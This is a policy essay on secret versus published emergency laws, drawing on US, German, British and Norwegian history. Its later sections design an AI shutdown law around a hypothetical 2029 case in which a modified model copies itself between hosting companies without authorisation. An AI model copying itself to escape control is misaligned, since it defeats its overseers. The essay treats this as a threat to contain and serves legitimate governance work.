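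The files also include an example of the executive updating a secret text. In June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in court. According to a memo from the same month, Justice Department lawyers were still revising one PEAD because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center infers that the document dealt with suspending habeas corpus. If so, the lawyers were keeping it in line with the law, as they should, and doing so better than the custodians of most public model laws. But nobody outside the executive could check whether they had understood the judgment or whether the revised document complied with it.

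Nothing in the released pages suggests that the Bush administration consulted Congress. That is weak evidence because the library withheld so much, but the Brennan Center has found no sign that any administration showed PEADs to the relevant committees, and the law does not require it. The Brennan Center's *Reining in the President's Emergency Powers* (2021) points out that presidents must tell at least eight congressional leaders about even the most sensitive covert operations. Congress is therefore more likely to learn about a covert operation abroad than about a prepared order to detain Americans at home.

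Several bills would change this. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, which Representative Steve Cohen introduced that June, would require the President to give existing PEADs to committees of both houses within 15 days, and new or revised ones within 30 days of approval. The documents would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees, the main oversight committees, and any other committee responsible for the subject. The bill would not require the President to publish them.

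The idea has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, put a disclosure section in the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), and a substitute text for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee kept it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, included a similar section in the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which he introduced in September 2025. None of these bills has become law. PolicyRisk's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* lists Cohen's bill as still in committee, and congress.wiki's *Protecting Our Democracy Act* records no progress on Schiff's since he introduced it. Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

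Even if Cohen's bill passed, it might not cover a prepared AI order. The bill covers documents that the government labels as PEADs and legal texts for use when an emergency "disrupts normal governmental or legislative processes". An AI model could do enormous damage to hospitals and banks while Congress was still sitting. The President's lawyers could then argue that a draft shutdown order without the PEAD label fell outside the bill. Adding a clause that covers every unsigned emergency order would bring such drafts within it.

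### West Germany's drawer laws

West Germany also wrote secret emergency laws, but there the secret got out. Its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, contained no general emergency powers, because Article 48 of the previous constitution had let presidents rule by decree and helped undermine German democracy before 1933. The United States, Britain and France kept the right to protect their troops in West Germany until German law gave the German authorities enough power to do so. Meanwhile, the West German government prepared emergency laws for wartime and kept them in its files. Germans called them *Schubladengesetze*, or drawer laws.

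Schultes (1967), an opponent of the government's plans, wrote in *Zur Diskussion über die Notstandsgesetzgebung* that much of this material had become public against the interior minister's will. A Frankfurt publisher had printed the texts in 1966. In May and again in September that year, the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, asked the federal prosecutor to investigate the responsible officials and politicians for betraying the constitution, a crime for which even preparation was punishable. The group suspected that the government meant to use the drawer laws without parliament if necessary, on the authority of the Allies.

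A parliamentary committee had gone further in its draft of May 1965, which would have let a small emergency parliament called the Joint Committee approve bills without publishing them. If war then prevented both the Bundestag (the lower house) and the Joint Committee from working, the government could carry out the measures in those bills. The draft's defenders could argue that at least some legislators would have approved the text in advance, whereas no member of Congress approves a PEAD.

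The constitutional lawyer Hans-Ulrich Evers thought this worse than the old power to rule by decree. As Schultes reports, Evers objected that neither citizens nor judges would know what the executive was doing, so courts could not control it. The old decrees were at least provisional and needed the ordinary legislature's approval. Evers wanted the government to bring any drawer law into force only as a temporary decree, and to stop applying it if the Bundestag or the Joint Committee refused consent. He also warned that a committee working permanently in secret would make opposition difficult, because its members would share state secrets with the government they were supposed to challenge.

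The drafting was done in the interior ministry, where most senior officials had begun their careers under the Nazis, according to the historian Diebel, who used the ministry's once-secret files. They tended to put the authority of the state ahead of democratic procedure. Diebel also finds that they gradually and reluctantly adapted to more liberal expectations as parliament, the unions and the states demanded a say. The officials could ignore such demands much more easily while a text was secret.

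The government gave up the drawer laws without replacing them, according to *Kooperationsbeispiele*, a history of the 1966–1969 coalition government. In October 1967 the cabinet approved seven ordinary emergency bills, which went through parliament in the normal way. The process for the constitutional amendment was more public. In November and December the Bundestag held five hearings with 42 experts, including supporters and opponents, and radio and television broadcast the hearings in full. Oberreuter (2018), in *Notstandsverfassung 1968*, credits the hearings with making the rules on the Joint Committee more precise. A suggestion by the trade union leader Ludwig Rosenberg also led to a rule that the state should look for volunteers before compelling people to work.

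Historians disagree about how much the hearings achieved. *Kooperationsbeispiele* argues that they drew far more publicity than their results warranted, since committee members had little intention of changing their basic plan. Much of the real bargaining happened outside the hearings. The Humanistische Union's *Appell der HU vor der zweiten Lesung der Notstandsverfassung* (1968) complained that the government had negotiated an essentially new text behind closed doors and handed it to the committees as drafting advice. Oberreuter, who is unsympathetic to the protesters, answers that many of them had stopped reading the drafts and would have opposed any emergency law at all. Both complaints may be justified, because even when a text is published, legislators can ignore criticism and critics can stop following the drafts.

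Discovery certainly damaged trust, though it is hard to say by how much. The unions and the student movement already opposed the amendment, and memories of Article 48 would have made any emergency law controversial. The package still passed, and the upper house approved it on 14 June 1968. Public pressure sped up the final votes, because leading Social Democrats wanted to quickly settle a matter that was dividing their party.

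The resulting constitution does not let the government carry out unpublished bills, but it requires the government to inform the Joint Committee of its plans for a state of defence. West Germany thus put the powers into public law and reserved the plans for a committee, an arrangement Germany still has.

### The Defense Resources Act

American planners also kept a draft bill, the Defense Resources Act, for a president to send to Congress in a major war. In 1984 the columnist Jack Anderson reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had the bill ready. He claimed it would in effect suspend the Bill of Rights and abolish private property. That August, Attorney General William French Smith objected to another FEMA text, a draft executive order, because it went beyond the agency's proper role of coordinating other departments.

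Three years later, during the Iran-Contra affair, the *Miami Herald* reported that the White House aide Oliver North had helped FEMA plan for suspending the Constitution. Representative Jack Brooks tried to ask North about this at the televised congressional hearings. The chairman, Senator Daniel Inouye, stopped him because the subject was classified.

These reports are weaker evidence than the German records, since they come mostly from journalists and mix up a bill, an order and a contingency plan. Anderson's description was probably exaggerated, because Congress cannot suspend the Bill of Rights by statute. The obvious way to correct him would have been to publish the bill with a plain explanation of each power. Instead, millions of viewers watched a senator prevent a member of Congress from asking about it, and stories about secret FEMA detention camps circulated for decades.

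The secrecy also made little sense for a draft bill. A president can sign an executive order without telling Congress first, but the Defense Resources Act was useless until Congress passed it. Members would have had to approve sweeping wartime powers in a text most of them had never seen, during the crisis that planners had spent years preparing for.

### Publishing part of it

Governments have several ways to keep some details secret while publishing the rest. One is a public law with a classified annex. The US Congress does this with its annual law authorising intelligence spending, which refers to a secret schedule of amounts. This works because the schedule tells agencies what they may spend and imposes no obligations on the public. An AI law could likewise have a secret annex telling officials how to recognise an escaped copy of a model. It could not safely use a secret annex to define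 which models the law covers, because a company would have no way of knowing whether it had to obey. In Europe, the company's lawyers would cite the tennis racket case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex to an aviation security regulation could not impose obligations on individuals.

A classified annex also makes appeals harder. A company that challenges a shutdown order needs to know why the official issued it. British courts sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. But special advocates usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. In an AI case this would be a severe handicap, because the company's own engineers would be the people best able to spot a technical mistake in the evidence.

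Showing the draft to a legislative committee protects secrets well and gives elected politicians some control. Members can refuse to fund a plan they dislike, and a committee of lawyers would probably notice a clause that abolished appeals. They would be less likely to notice that an order was technically impossible, and they could not ask an independent engineer who lacked a security clearance. Evers's warning also applies here, because an opposition member who has read the secret text and stayed silent will find it hard to attack it later.

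Committee disclosure can also favour the largest companies. Officials need engineers from AI developers and hosting companies to test whether emergency orders would work, so they would probably give clearances to a few people at the big firms. Small hosts, hospitals and civil liberties groups would not be able to read the law, so secrecy meant to stop companies from gaming it would mostly exclude the companies' critics.

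A third arrangement, which Mason recommends for Britain's new War Book, is to publish the principles and keep the operational plans secret. He accepts that the book itself must be classified Secret or above, but he calls the principles behind emergency laws and the national defence plan a "vital" subject for public debate. He argues that the British public has almost no idea what the state might ask of it in a war. He also thinks a modern attack may start with disinformation and sabotage, leaving no last days of peace in which to explain this to the public.

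He wants the government to go beyond a debate among experts by sending every household a leaflet on what to do in a major crisis, as Sweden has done, and regularly polling people on what controls over information they expect in wartime. He would allow limits on free speech only through primary legislation. An AI version of the leaflet could tell businesses how much notice to expect before a model goes offline and which services would come back first.

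A weakness of Mason's position is that officials would draft the powers largely in secret before Parliament saw them as a bill, and a debate about principles is unlikely to catch a bad clause. For example, almost everyone would agree that a shutdown order should be proportionate and open to appeal, but they would disagree about whether the model stays off during the appeal. They could find out what the government had decided only by reading the text.

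The remaining option is to release the draft after a set time. Drafters who know that the public will read their work in five years may be more careful, and historians can hold them to account. But delayed release doesn't help anyone correct the current version. The records of the later Bush reviews took 14 years or more to reach the public, and most of the pages stayed closed. Drafts about AI go out of date so quickly that a much shorter delay would be enough. Once officials have replaced a plan and fixed its weaknesses, the old version is little help to an attacker. Similarly, software researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

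### What an AI law can show and a plan can hide

Bank failure is a good test of the argument that publishing emergency laws causes panic, because panic is a real danger there. Since the 2008 crisis, the United States and the European Union have both passed laws that let officials take over a large failing bank. These powers are public in full, and publishing them did not cause bank runs. Depositors fear news that officials are about to use them on their own bank. Large American banks also have to give regulators a plan for their own failure, with a short public section and a much longer confidential one.

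The same should hold for AI. Publishing a draft early reduces the risk of panic, because investors learn nothing new from a text that has been on a ministry's website for three years but a great deal from a bill that appears without warning. An unscheduled revision could still alarm people, but a ministry that updates its draft every six months can put most changes into the next routine version and keep the date of any planned use secret.

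Hiding the triggers is a poor way to stop companies from gaming them, though the fear that they will is partly justified. Developers have to know a compute threshold to obey it, and the thresholds in California, New York and the EU are already public. If the trigger for a shutdown order is that a system is copying itself without authorisation, nobody can get around it by training a slightly smaller model. There is a stronger case for keeping the detection methods secret, because someone who knew what officials were looking for could disguise the copies. The American tax authority similarly publishes the tax rules but keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit.

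Chatham House wants governments to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic activation makes it even more important to publish the conditions, because courts and companies can't tell whether secret conditions have been met. Chatham House also recommends diplomatic back-channels away from public scrutiny, and those belong with the operational plans.

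| Material | Who should see it before a crisis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, on what conditions, for how long, with what appeals and penalties | Everyone | Courts and companies need it, and it gives an evader little help |
| Definitions and compute thresholds | Everyone | Companies cannot comply with a secret threshold |
| Draft regulations and standard orders | Everyone, with recipients' names left blank | Hosts and customers can adapt their contracts and arrange backups |
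| Methods for detecting escaped copies | A committee and cleared engineers | An evader could disguise the copies |
| Contact lists, and the sequence for disconnecting hosts | The people who would carry out the plan, and a committee | An attacker could target the contacts or move copies to the last hosts on the list |
| Intelligence about particular threats | A committee, with later release | Publication could expose sources and unrepaired weaknesses |
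| Faults found in exercises | A committee at once, everyone after repair | Attackers could use an open fault, while outsiders can learn from a closed one |

Almost everything in a bill or a standard order belongs in the top three rows. The rest is operational, and a legislature would not normally vote on it. A clause may occasionally reveal a real secret, such as the one about water pumps. Drafters can usually avoid this by describing the harm in general terms, for instance as interference with the water supply, and putting the technical detail in the confidential plan.

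A government can publish a draft before it is ready to endorse it. Britain's Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, regularly publishes draft bills that ministers have not accepted. An AI security institute or a parliamentary committee could publish an emergency text in the same way, labelled as not being government policy. Officials could still discuss earlier versions in private, and ministers would not have to defend every clause.

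A signed order may have to stay confidential for a few hours while engineers disconnect the servers, so that whoever controls the copies gets no warning. After that, the government should publish the order and the legal power behind it, removing only details that would help an attacker. The Commerce Department never did this with its June letter to Anthropic.

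## How can a legislature avoid passing an outdated draft in a rush?

In March 2020 the British and Norwegian governments both used emergency laws drafted before Covid-19 existed. Britain had an unpublished bill for an influenza pandemic. Norway had a draft emergency powers law in a commission's report that had been public since the previous summer. In both countries, parliament finished with the bill six days after the government produced it. Norway's parliament rewrote the bill in that time, while Britain's changed little.

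### Britain's Coronavirus Act

Hammond and Sweeney (2020) explain in *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat paper dated 9 March, that the draft influenza bill "formed the basis" of the new bill. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is dated 21 January, ten days before Britain confirmed its first cases. It has a placeholder for the name of the minister who would vouch that the bill was compatible with human rights.

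The government reused plans for temporarily registering retired nurses and other health workers, and for covering staff against negligence claims. Officials thought they could safely build on the old work. The legal requirements for a new contagious disease of this kind were "not fundamentally distinct" from those for influenza, according to an official paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

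Departments did check the draft. They had to confirm that measures they had rejected for influenza were still unnecessary, say what else the new virus might require, and show that each provision needed an Act. But the bill also gave them a chance to add other measures. The environment department asked for powers to demand information from food companies. Officials had drafted these powers for Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The health department added a change to pension rules because an Act was quicker than regulations, which would have required a public consultation that could not finish in time.

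The government introduced the bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March after three sitting days. It had 102 sections and 29 schedules. Officials had aimed for 31 March, so the prepared text did help the bill pass quickly.

Ministers never used several of the powers. They never started the scheme of unpaid leave for emergency volunteers, and in England they never brought into force the clause allowing a mental health patient to be detained on one doctor's opinion instead of two. The food industry cooperated voluntarily. Only eight English councils used the clause relaxing their duties to provide social care. The powers may still have been justified, because officials meant them for use only if needed and a worse epidemic might have required them all. But members had three days to examine the bill and spent some of that time on clauses that nobody ended up using.

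The powers that mattered most in England came from an older law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Swinson (2023), a senior health department official who gave evidence to the Inquiry, explains that ministers used it to make the lockdown rules. They signed the first set on 26 March, the day after the Coronavirus Act became law. The 1984 Act let them restrict gatherings and close businesses, and its emergency procedure let the rules take effect before Parliament voted. The Coronavirus Act also contained a power over gatherings, but ministers never used it in England. Scottish ministers relied on the new Act for their first lockdown.

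The influenza draft reflected a plan to cope with a peak of illness by finding more staff, relaxing rules and managing the dead. On 9 March officials still expected to use many of the bill's measures at the peak, but two weeks later the policy was to close much of the country. Parliament therefore examined the Coronavirus Act before it passed, but not the pandemic's most intrusive rules. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the 1984 Act is a useful starting point for other laws, but its emergency procedure created serious obstacles to parliamentary scrutiny.

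Getting two new sets of rules within two days also confused the police. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first charges and found that all 44 under the Coronavirus Act were wrong, as were 12 of the 187 under the lockdown regulations. The Act let officers direct or remove people who might be infectious, but they had used it against people who were simply away from home. An AI emergency law could cause the same confusion if it overlapped with telecommunications or export law, so each standard order should state which power it relies on and what the official must prove.

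### Norway's Corona Act

The Norwegian government appointed a commission in February 2018 to consider whether the country needed a general emergency powers law for peacetime. The commission reported in 2019 (NOU 2019:13), and the justice ministry invited comments that August (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, *Høring*, 2019). Under the commission's draft, the government could override statutes by regulation in an extraordinary crisis, subject to a six-month limit. It would have to notify parliament within ten days, and a third of the votes there could repeal a regulation.

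NOAS (2019), an organisation that supports asylum seekers, replied in December that the criteria for an extraordinary crisis were very vague and that the commission had not shown why Norway needed such a law. The ministry had apparently not finished working through the replies when the pandemic began.

On 18 March 2020 the cabinet approved a Covid-19 bill, the Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Midlertidig lov om forskriftshjemmel for å avhjelpe konsekvenser av utbrudd av Covid-19* (2020). It kept the six-month limit and the one-third vote but widened the power. The commission had wanted to protect critical functions of society and other weighty interests, while the bill covered disruption to any "normal" function. The ministry also wrote in its notes that the necessity requirement should not be interpreted strictly. It had not held a public consultation, but had asked the other ministries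 what powers they might want and heard from a few affected bodies, including the Supreme Court.

A special parliamentary committee took up the bill the next day. Just after six in the evening it emailed eight reviewers: five law professors, the bar association, the judges' association and the national human rights institution. It asked for their answers, with any alternative wording, by noon on Friday, less than 18 hours later. All eight replied. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra den særskilte komité for å behandle spesielle saker vedrørende korona-krisen* (2020), the committee's report, appeared on Saturday with a new text of the bill.

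| | Government's bill, 18 March | Committee's text, 21 March |
|---|---|---|
| How long the Act lasts | Six months | One month |
| Statutes the government can override | Any, within the limits of the constitution and human rights law | About 60 named statutes |
| When ordinary lawmaking would be fast enough | No rule in the bill | The government may not use the Act |
| When regulations take effect | At once | One day after parliament receives written notice |
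| How a third of members can stop a regulation | By voting to repeal it | By objecting in writing, after which the government must revoke it |
| Review by courts | No separate clause | Courts can examine both the regulation and any decision made under it |

Some of the reviewers' wording entered the Act almost unchanged. In Stortinget's *Vurderinger og innspill til Prop. 56 L (2019-2020)* (2020), which collects the replies, the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed the clause on the courts, and the committee copied most of it. Graver also wanted to limit the Act to "critical" or weighty functions and "significant" harm. The committee accepted this only in part, replacing "normal" functions with "central" ones.

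Another professor, Eivind Smith, found a more basic mistake. He wrote that the constitution does not allow a third of parliament's members to repeal a regulation, because parliament makes binding decisions by majority. Overnight, he proposed instead that the government be required to withdraw or amend a rule within two days if a third of members said they would not vote for it. The committee adopted the idea but required the government to act immediately. The faulty clause came from the 2019 draft, which had already been through an expert commission and a public consultation.

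Norway's parliament passed the new text unanimously on 21 and 24 March, according to Stortinget's *The Corona Act* (2020). Over the next two months, the government used the Act to issue 32 regulations, and objecting members of parliament blocked parts of five, according to Stortinget's *Corona Act repealed* (2020). Parliament extended the Act once, for a month, and repealed it on 27 May. The government could evidently still act under the tighter limits.

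The comparison with Britain doesn't isolate the effect of procedure, because Norway had a minority government that needed other parties' votes, while the British government had a majority of about 80 in the Commons. Even if a British committee had sent the bill to eight professors, ministers could have rejected every suggestion.

### What ministers should have to explain

In a 2009 report, the House of Lords Constitution Committee proposed that a government wanting to hurry a bill through should first answer a standard set of questions. It would have to explain why the haste is necessary, whether it is necessary for every part of the bill, and whether existing law is enough. It would also have to say whether interested groups and parliamentary committees have had a chance to influence the text, whether the bill expires, and how Parliament will review it afterwards. UK Parliament's *Constitution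 Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009) adds the principle that governments should fast-track bills only in exceptional circumstances. By January 2010 the government had agreed to justify each request in the bill's explanatory notes and in a statement to the House, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010).

The question about existing law would have been the most useful in 2020. In Britain, members would have learned from a full answer that ministers could already order a lockdown under the 1984 Act, and that members should pay attention to how ministers would use it. In Norway, Graver complained that the bill did not survey existing powers. The 2019 commission had surveyed them and concluded that existing emergency law largely covered foreseeable crises.

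In Britain, officials working on negligence cover wrote in March that they could not yet discuss the claims procedure with the health bodies and insurers concerned, because that would reveal the clause. Ministers had agreed five days earlier that confidential talks with trusted outside groups should begin, but this team was still waiting for permission.

Ministers can also ignore questions. Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, told the Lords during a later fast-tracked bill that the government had failed to answer two of the 14 questions. The committee once called the routine fast-tracking of laws for Northern Ireland "constitutionally unacceptable", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*, but Parliament passed the bill anyway. A stronger rule would delay the main debate until the answers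 were complete. With a prepared draft, this would take almost no extra time, because the draft's custodian could write most of the answers in advance and update them at each review.

None of these questions is about the age of the text, presumably because the committee was thinking of bills written for the occasion. A legislature that expects to receive prepared drafts needs to add a question about when the draft was written.

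### A statement of what has changed

A short statement published with the bill could give the date of each clause's last revision and list relevant changes in the technology, the law and the institutions since then. It could also identify any clauses officials added or removed for the crisis, with a marked-up comparison against the last published version.

Norway's bill had a rough version of this. One paragraph explained how the bill's power differed from the commission's, and Smith quoted it to show that the new power went considerably further. The ministry's own explanation gave its critics one of their best arguments, as such a statement should.

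British MPs had no earlier draft to compare the Coronavirus Bill with. A committee of MPs later found that the influenza draft had received no scrutiny, and recommended that governments prepare new drafts for future emergencies and give them to Parliament before using them (WiredGov's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws*). A comparison in March 2020 would have shown members that the food clauses came from Brexit planning. It probably would not have shown them the bigger problem, because officials asked what had changed since the influenza work would honestly have answered that the legal requirements were much the same.

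A list of changes includes only what the drafters have noticed, so the statement should also list the assumptions behind the text. The influenza draft assumed, in effect, that the government would manage the epidemic's peak and would not confine people to their homes. In an AI shutdown bill, the assumptions might be that the developer still controls the model, that the copies are running in the country, and that a hosting company can disconnect one customer without cutting off others. An engineer needs only minutes to check three such assumptions against the facts of an incident, but would need most of a day to find them by reading 40 clauses.

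### Sunset clauses and what happens when they run out

The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and while Parliament was debating it, MPs gained a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. The Commons renewed them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote that October. New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022) reports that a committee of MPs complained that these votes were "take it or leave it". An MP who objected to one power could remove it only by voting against them all, including those that helped hospitals find staff. Ministers did drop some powers early, and most of the rest lapsed on time in March 2022.

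Other temporary laws have lasted much longer than their first deadline. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within eight days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and set it to expire after six months. It kept renewing or replacing the law until it passed a permanent Act in 2000. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. When the emergency ended two years later, several of the powers had become part of ordinary law. The US Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the PATRIOT Act.

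These cases show why a deadline alone is a weak protection. When the deadline arrives, the officials who use the power know the most about the threat, and legislators fear being blamed if they let the power lapse and something happens soon after. The cases are famous partly because the laws lasted, so they don't show how often legislatures renew temporary powers in general.

Norway's renewal was better designed. To extend the Act, the government had to introduce another bill, *Endringer i midlertidig lov om forskriftshjemmel for å avhjelpe konsekvenser av utbrudd* (2020), which reviewed the regulations the government had made so far and how it had made them. Members could have amended that bill. By then, they also had a month's experience to judge by, and the most urgent work was done.

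An AI shutdown act passed in a crisis could reasonably last 30 days, with any extension requiring a new bill and a report on every order issued under the act. Legislators could also use the renewal to correct definitions that had turned out to be wrong. A company might ignore an order and wait for the act to expire, so the act should say that anyone who disobeys an order while the act is in force can still be penalized after it expires.

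### Passing less on the first day

A short bill with one purpose is much safer to pass quickly than a long one. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's list of hurried bills includes some that only repaired a mistake, such as a Scottish bill of 1982 that reversed the unintended effects of an earlier repeal. A member could quickly read and understand a bill like that, which was impossible with the Coronavirus Bill.

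In an AI emergency, the first act could contain only the power to stop the system causing harm, a way to appeal, and protection for companies that obey. Licensing, safety standards and other measures would go into a full bill that gets normal scrutiny. Norway followed a similar sequence in March 2020, when the government used the Corona Act to make temporary rules on court procedure. Parliament then put these rules, with some additions, into a separate temporary law that took effect the day the Corona Act ended. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Endringer i midlertidig lov om tilpasninger i prosessregelverket* shows that the government later asked to extend that law, so splitting the work in two doesn't guarantee that temporary rules end quickly.

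Norway's first act was short but broad. The committee's list of about 60 statutes covered criminal procedure, working hours, immigration and disputes between neighbours. Eirik Holmøyvik, another of the eight reviewers, doubted that the government needed such a broad power. He wrote that in the time parliament spent on the enabling act, it could have passed many of the specific changes the government had mentioned. Smith similarly noted that important regulations also take time to draft, so going through parliament might add only a few days.

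That argument is weaker for AI, where a few days may matter a lot, but it still applies to everything except the shutdown order.

If the prepared draft is long, its custodian can divide it into separable parts, each with its own definitions, start date and expiry date, so that members can pass some immediately and leave others for later. This protects a legislature only if its members can choose among the parts. Under the Coronavirus Act, ministers could switch individual powers on and off, but Parliament had no such choice in its six-monthly votes. In Norway, a third of members could reject one provision and leave the rest of a regulation in force, and they used that right against five regulations.

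The drafter should keep each power in the same part of the draft as its limits, appeal process and compensation, so that a government cannot adopt one without the others.

### Getting expert answers overnight

The Norwegian review is the best evidence that outsiders can improve an emergency bill within a day. But the reviewers were unusually well prepared, because they were responding to a new version of a familiar idea. The 2019 report had been public for months, and Smith knew that its draft had met serious objections from academics, interest groups and politicians. An engineer who first saw a shutdown bill at six in the evening would do much worse by noon the next day.

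They also complained about the deadline. Smith, who had to chair a meeting on Friday morning, limited himself to selected points. Graver said he had little time to draft amendments and would have preferred a broad consultation. All eight panel members were lawyers or lawyers' organisations, which suited a bill about the balance of power between government and parliament. A panel for an AI bill would also need engineers and someone from a hospital or bank that depends on the affected systems.

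A legislature should choose these people in advance. It could keep a list of about 20, including some nominated by the opposition, and send them each revision of the public draft. They would disclose any links to AI companies. On the day, the committee would ask them for replacement wording along with objections, as the Norwegian committee did. Smith's reply was so useful because he supplied a clause parliament could adopt.

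The reviewers should also consider whether the legislature and courts will be able to work during the emergency. Norway's human rights institution (NIM), one of the eight reviewers, raised this a few years later, when the government proposed new crisis powers. In its *Høringsuttalelse om endringer i sivilbeskyttelsesloven* (2024), NIM objected that crisis laws tend to concentrate on giving the government enough power, when they should also protect the work of parliament and judges. An AI incident that disrupts networks could leave a legislative committee without email or video calls, so the committee needs a meeting room, paper copies and a list of telephone numbers.

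### A 48-hour check of a two-year-old bill

Suppose a country with a British-style parliament last revised its AI shutdown bill in March 2027. On a Monday in March 2029, officials learn that a modified version of a powerful model is copying itself between hosting companies, and one company refuses to disconnect it. The government wants to pass the bill that week.

At nine on Monday morning it publishes the text, its answers to the Lords committee's questions, and a statement of changes and assumptions. By eleven a parliamentary committee has sent them to ten people from its list: four lawyers, four engineers, the head of a hospital's computer systems and a former judge. The ten have until nine on Tuesday morning to reply. Meanwhile the government's drafting lawyers check every cross-reference against current law, and the AI security institute compares the assumptions with what it knows about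 the incident.

On Tuesday the committee goes through the replies in public with the minister's lawyers. It starts from the rule that a clause stays in the bill only if the government expects to need it within 30 days, and everything else waits for the full bill. By the evening it has made these decisions on the draft's 12 clauses.

| Clause in the 2027 draft | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
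| Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Nobody knows how much computing the modified model required | Change: cover any AI system that is copying itself without authorisation |
| Applies once the developer certifies that it has lost control | The developer denies that the modified model is its own | Change: the minister makes the finding, on written advice from the AI security institute |
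| The technology secretary signs orders | The government abolished that post in 2028 | Change: any Secretary of State can sign |
| Orders go to the developer | The developer cannot reach the copies | Change: orders can go to anyone who controls the servers |
| The recipient disconnects the network first and keeps the disks | The engineers confirm that this is still the right sequence | Keep |
| Customers cannot sue a company for obeying an order | The reluctant company says this is its main worry | Keep |
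| A judge hears any appeal within 72 hours | The courts confirm that a judge is available | Keep |
| Ministers can halt all large training runs | The incident does not involve training | Drop |
| Companies need a licence for new frontier models | The system would take months to set up | Drop |
| Ministers can amend other Acts by regulation | No department can name an Act that it needs to amend | Drop |
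| Fines follow the scale in a 2026 Act | Parliament repealed that Act in 2028 | Change: state the maximum fine in the bill |
| The Act expires after two years | Officials expect the work to take about three weeks | Change: 30 days, with extension only by a new bill |

Only three of the 12 clauses remain unchanged. Several of the corrections are easy, such as those for the abolished post and the repealed Act, and a custodian who reviewed the draft every six months would have made them long before. The change from developers to hosting companies determines whether the law works at all, and it comes from comparing the assumptions with the facts.

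The dropped clauses would cause the most argument. A security official might say that a ban on training could be needed next week if the model's controllers start building a successor. Under the committee's rule, the minister would have to produce some evidence of that. If the evidence arrived on Thursday, the government could bring the ban back as its own short bill, though Parliament might then lose two or three days. The rule also gives companies a reason to object to everything in the hope of stripping the bill, so the committee, not the reviewers, decides what stays.

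Early on Wednesday, an engineer who has not seen the bill tries to carry out a sample order under the corrected text on a test server. The lawyers fix whatever confuses her. Parliament receives the final version and the table above by nine and can begin its debate.

Two days is a long time to wait if the copies are attacking hospitals. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could apply in the meantime. On the first day, a country without such a law could pass the corrected definition and finding, along with the five clauses on who signs an order, who receives it, how to carry it out, lawsuits and appeals. These would expire after a week, and the check would continue on the version meant to replace them.

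Before the debate, the committee should also ask the engineers whether an order under this bill would have ended the incident that began on Monday. If half the copies are running abroad, it would not have, and members need to know that before they vote.
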